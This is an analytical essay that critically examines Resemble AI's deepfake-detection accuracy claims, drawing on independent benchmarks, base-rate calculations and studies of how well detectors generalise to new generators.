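Ahmed argues that employees can't be expected to spot fakes, citing a University of Florida study in which more than 2,200 participants did no better than guessing at telling deepfake faces from real ones. The study is good evidence about still photographs of faces, but an employee who receives a strange payment request has other clues, such as whether the amount and timing make sense. Ahmed rightly notes, though, that a careful attacker can make the request seem routine.

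Ahmed proposes putting deepfake checks inside software employees already use. Resemble AI's Microsoft Teams integration checks voices and faces during live meetings. The company's Copilot plugin checks files people receive outside meetings.

Like the free detector of 2024, the plugin works only if somebody thinks to use it. Ahmed says people should have a way to check "when they have reason to question" something, but the most dangerous fakes raise no suspicion. The Teams integration comes closer to his spam filter and red screen. A company could make the plugin more useful by requiring a check on every voice note that approves a payment. But calling back on a known number would catch human impressionists as well as deepfakes.

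## How accurate is Resemble Detect, and can it keep up with new generators?

Ahmed's advice to employers depends on the detector's accuracy. In published tests on short speech clips, recent versions of Resemble Detect were wrong about 0.5% to 3.3% of the time. There is much less evidence of how accurate it is on noisy recordings, live calls, images and video.

### The company's accuracy figures

In his written testimony of April 2024, Ahmed gave the detector's accuracy as "up to 98%", but he dropped the "up to" when he spoke to the senators. The next model, DETECT-2B, achieved 94% across more than 30 languages, according to TB and colleagues. The lower figure could reflect a worse detector or a harder test. According to SiliconANGLE, the company claimed 98% again in December 2025, this time for DETECT-3B Omni across 38 languages.

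Resemble AI currently claims 99.5% accuracy for DETECT-World, but only on audio. Its product page advertises "up to 99.5% accuracy" alongside examples of a detected image and video. TB and colleagues report 95.8% for images and 98.2% for video. These figures come from the company's own tests on 1,000 files of each kind, according to Resemble AI's *Benchmarks for Deepfake Detection and Watermarking*.

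The company's figures for images and video also contain mistakes. TB and colleagues write that the older DETECT-3B Omni caught 98.69% of fake videos and passed 94.01% of real ones, but was 80.96% accurate overall. These numbers can't all come from one test, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the other two rates and must lie between them. The older model's image figures have the same problem. The advertised 17-point improvement in video accuracy is therefore unreliable. For DETECT-World, the benchmarks page swaps the two error rates given in the launch post, so a buyer can't tell whether the model wrongly flags about 1% or 2% of real videos.

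The audio figure has better support. It comes from Podonos, a start-up that evaluates voice AI. The company's *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* describes a fixed set of 4,524 English-language clips that mixes real speech with clones from modern commercial tools. Podonos keeps the correct answers private and scores every system the same way. DETECT-World wrongly flagged 0.66% of the real clips and missed 0.40% of the fakes. Those rates imply that about half the clips were fake, so the detector raised about 15 false alarms and missed about nine fakes.

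In *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results* (May 2026), Ahmed explains well why outside tests matter. He complains that almost every vendor publishes a figure near 99%, but that vendors choose their own test clips and thresholds and may even train on the clips. By that standard, his company's earlier claims of 98% deserve little weight unless an outside test supports them.

The Podonos benchmark has weaknesses too. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* explains that companies can download the clips, run their own detectors and send in the results, so they can study the clips even without the answers. DFBench, a speech leaderboard from 2025, has 4,524 unlabelled clips, exactly as many as the Podonos benchmark. If these are the same clips, companies have had a long time to study them. Resemble AI has also worked with Podonos to evaluate one of its voice generators, though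 this doesn't show bias.

DETECT-World ranked first when Podonos had tested 18 systems, according to Resemble AI. Podonos has since expanded the list to 28, and Neural Defend now leads with 99.93%. The difference between 99.93% and 99.47% is only about 20 clips, and 13 systems score above 95%, so the test may now be too easy to separate the best detectors.

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) is an academic leaderboard that covers 14 datasets. On August 19, 2026, DETECT-3B Omni had the third-lowest average equal error rate on it, according to Modulate's *Deepfake Detection*. Modulate, a competitor, came first with 1.1%. Resemble Detect is evidently among the best audio detectors on tests like these, but Resemble still calls it "#1" on its product page, which is out of date at least for Podonos.

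### The July 2026 study

The study of content and demographics that Ahmed co-wrote in July 2026 gives useful error rates for DETECT-3B Omni, though it wasn't designed to measure how well the detector works in everyday use. Müller and colleagues found that the detector classified about 98.3% of the 10,240 clips correctly. It caught about 99.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 3% of the real recordings.

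Müller and colleagues say the detector was not trained on these clips, and they present its high accuracy as a sign that it generalises. But a new clip can come from a generator the detector was trained on, and the researchers don't say that any of the eight generators was new to it. Two were Resemble AI's own Chatterbox models. A version of XTTS made some of the other fakes, and the company's product page lists XTTS among the generators it covers.

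The recordings were also easy to work with. Native speakers of US English read out single sentences, mostly written by a language model, and the researchers saved the recordings as high-quality, uncompressed files. The paper presents phone monitoring as a key use of the detector, but a phone line removes much of the detail in a voice, so we can't tell from the study how often the detector would be wrong on real calls.

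The paper doesn't mention whether the researchers turned off Chatterbox's default watermark, which a detector can learn to use as a shortcut. The watermark could have helped the detector catch the quarter of the fakes that came from Chatterbox, but it can't explain the overall result. The detector missed about 23 of the 5,120 fakes. Even if all 23 came from the other six generators, the detector still caught 99.4% of their clips.

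### How often is an alarm right?

A detector that is right 98% of the time can still raise mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of fakes among everything it checks, is low.

Suppose a phone company scans 100,000 calls, of which 100 are fake, and the detector performs as it did in the July study. It would catch about 100 fakes but also flag about 3,000 genuine calls (3% of 99,900), so only about 3% of the flagged calls would be fake.

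Now suppose reporters use it on 1,000 suspicious clips, half of which are fake. It catches about 498 fakes and wrongly flags about 15 genuine clips, so about 97% of the clips it flags are fake.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

DETECT-World's better results on the Podonos benchmark improve both cases, but they don't remove the problem:

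| What the detector checks | Share that is fake | Correct alarms at the July study's rates | Correct alarms at DETECT-World's Podonos rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 phone calls | 0.1% | 3% | 13% |
| 1,000 suspicious clips | 50% | 97% | 99% |

This is a serious problem for Ahmed's proposal that platforms build in detection as they do spam filters. Spam makes up a large share of email, but deepfakes are probably a tiny share of calls and uploads. At the July study's rates, a phone company that automatically blocked every flagged call would block about 30 genuine calls for each fake. At DETECT-World's rates, it would block about seven.

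The detector could still be useful as a first filter. It would flag about 3,100 of 100,000 calls, including nearly all the fakes, and the company could then apply a second check to the flagged calls. The company could also raise the threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more fakes.

An alarm about a suspicious clip may be weaker evidence than it looks to a reporter. The 97% figure holds only if the clip is as easy to judge as the ones in the study, and the clips that reporters need help with are often harder. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that gives journalists access to forensic experts. According to its *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, the force got no reliable result in 36% of the cases it analysed, for reasons such as poor media quality or unrepresentative training data.

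### Tests on harder material

Independent researchers have tested other commercial detectors on more realistic or more difficult material, with much worse results. None of the three tests below included Resemble Detect.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, as available in December 2024, on media that people had flagged as possibly fake that year. People had flagged the media on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. The highest accuracy was 89% on audio, 82% on images and 78% on video. The researchers estimate that trained human analysts would reach at least 90%.

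Even the audio result may be too favourable. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. Some labels therefore depended partly on the same kind of product that was being tested.

Commercial tools did even worse on political deepfakes. For *Fit for Purpose?* (October 2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues collected 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, but no separate audio recordings. Reality Defender was the most accurate of nine commercial tools tested on the images, at 93.5%. The best of three tested on the videos was 77.3% accurate. Most of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time.

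*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026) tested five commercial services on 100 images chosen to be hard, including face swaps, small AI edits to real photos, and heavily compressed pictures. Because 79 of the images were fake, always answering "fake" would score 79%. The services scored between 41% and 96%.

The three lowest-scoring services didn't flag any of the 21 real images, but they missed between 65% and 75% of the fakes. Two of them usually gave fakes higher scores than real images, so much of their failure to catch fakes came from setting the threshold too high for these images. But a buyer can find a better threshold only by testing the detector on files known to be real or fake. The test used just 100 images, so it can show particular weaknesses but doesn't give a good estimate of everyday accuracy.

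These studies are a good reason to doubt that 98% or 99% accuracy would carry over to difficult real-world media, but they don't show that Resemble Detect would do as badly as the tools they tested. A single company's results can vary a lot between tests. For example, Reality Defender scored 93.5% on the political images, 85% on VendorBench-100 and 71.3% on Podonos' audio clips.

### Can detectors keep up?

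Ahmed acknowledges that detection is hard. In December 2025 he told SiliconANGLE that most detectors were "extremely fragile" and that a filter or compression could throw them off completely.

Academic tests support him. *VoiceWukong* evaluated 12 detectors on voices from 34 commercial and open-source tools, including versions the researchers had altered. The best detector had an equal error rate of 13.5%, and all the others were above 20%. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) found that re-recording fake speech through a loudspeaker and microphone raised the best open model's equal error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%. Ahmed says his company's detector resists this kind of attack, but the SiliconANGLE article gives no error rate.

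Detectors also have difficulty with live AI agents. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 200 video conversations between people and AI agents for *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*. The best of the four openly available audio detectors they tested had an equal error rate of 23%. They didn't test Resemble Detect.

The people in the calls seem to have done better than the detectors. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI. They could see the agent's odd movements and notice its slow replies, so their task was easier than judging a voice alone. Still, the result complicates Ahmed's view that people can't be expected to spot fakes.

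Ahmed's main answer to fragility is to keep making synthetic training data with the latest generators. There is good evidence for this approach. When Chandra and colleagues retrained open audio detectors on part of their 2024 collection, the best reached 86% accuracy on the rest, close to the 89% of the best commercial model. They suggest that commercial detectors may perform better mainly because they have better training data.

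*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, a competitor that continually updates its detector through a contest between people who make fakes and people who detect them. They compared successive versions of the detector on media from generators that were missing from an older version's training data. They measured AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random fake higher than a random real item. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

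Fresh training data helps a detector keep up with new generators but doesn't make it reliable. BitMind's updated detector still caught only 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 when Miyachi and Uys set its false-positive rate at 1%.

Ahmed also says his company can add coverage of a new technique "in under an hour". This may be true of the training step, but the company first has to learn that a generator exists and get enough samples of its output. It should also check that the update hasn't made the detector worse at something else. If criminals keep a generator private, the company may have no samples until after an attack. Resemble AI sells versions that run without an internet connection, and customers who use them have to install updates themselves.

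Resemble AI warns on its *DETECT-World* page that detectors that rely only on known patterns can miss more fakes until their makers update them. DETECT-World's physical checks are supposed to reduce this problem.

The best published evidence that Resemble Detect can keep up with new generators is an internal test on Haotian AI, a face-swapping tool that scammers use in live video calls. TB and colleagues report that DETECT-World caught about 95% of Haotian AI's fakes without having trained on them, while leading academic detectors missed nearly all of them. That is impressive if it holds up, but they don't say how many clips they tested or how many real videos the detector wrongly flagged at the same setting.

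Haotian is also only partly new to DETECT-World, whose training data included other real-time face-swapping tools. The detector may have recognised features that such tools share, so this result doesn't establish TB and colleagues' claim that "the physics were wrong, and that was enough". At a 95% detection rate, it misses about one fake in 20, compared with about one in 100 in the company's main video test.

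The launch post says coverage "does not degrade on novel attack types", a much stronger claim than this evidence supports. The wording on the product page is more cautious. In answer to a question about keeping up without retraining, it says the new design makes the detector faster to train on new generators and gives it "a head start".

### What a score can tell you

At a 2024 hearing, Ahmed promised tools that would "instantly tell" real from fake. The evidence better supports Colman's view, given at the same hearing, that a detection score is one signal among many. Ahmed's company now cautions that a score isn't proof, though it still promises "a verdict and an explanation" on its product page.

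Even the probability is easy to misread. TB and colleagues say the score is calibrated, which should mean that about 90% of the items that score 90% are fake, but this can be true only for a particular base rate. Suppose a company calibrates its detector on clips, half of which are fake, then uses it on the 100,000 phone calls, of which only one in 1,000 is fake. A call that scores 90% has only about a 0.9% chance of being fake. Other evidence, such as a false caller ID or an unusual request for money, could make that chance much higher.
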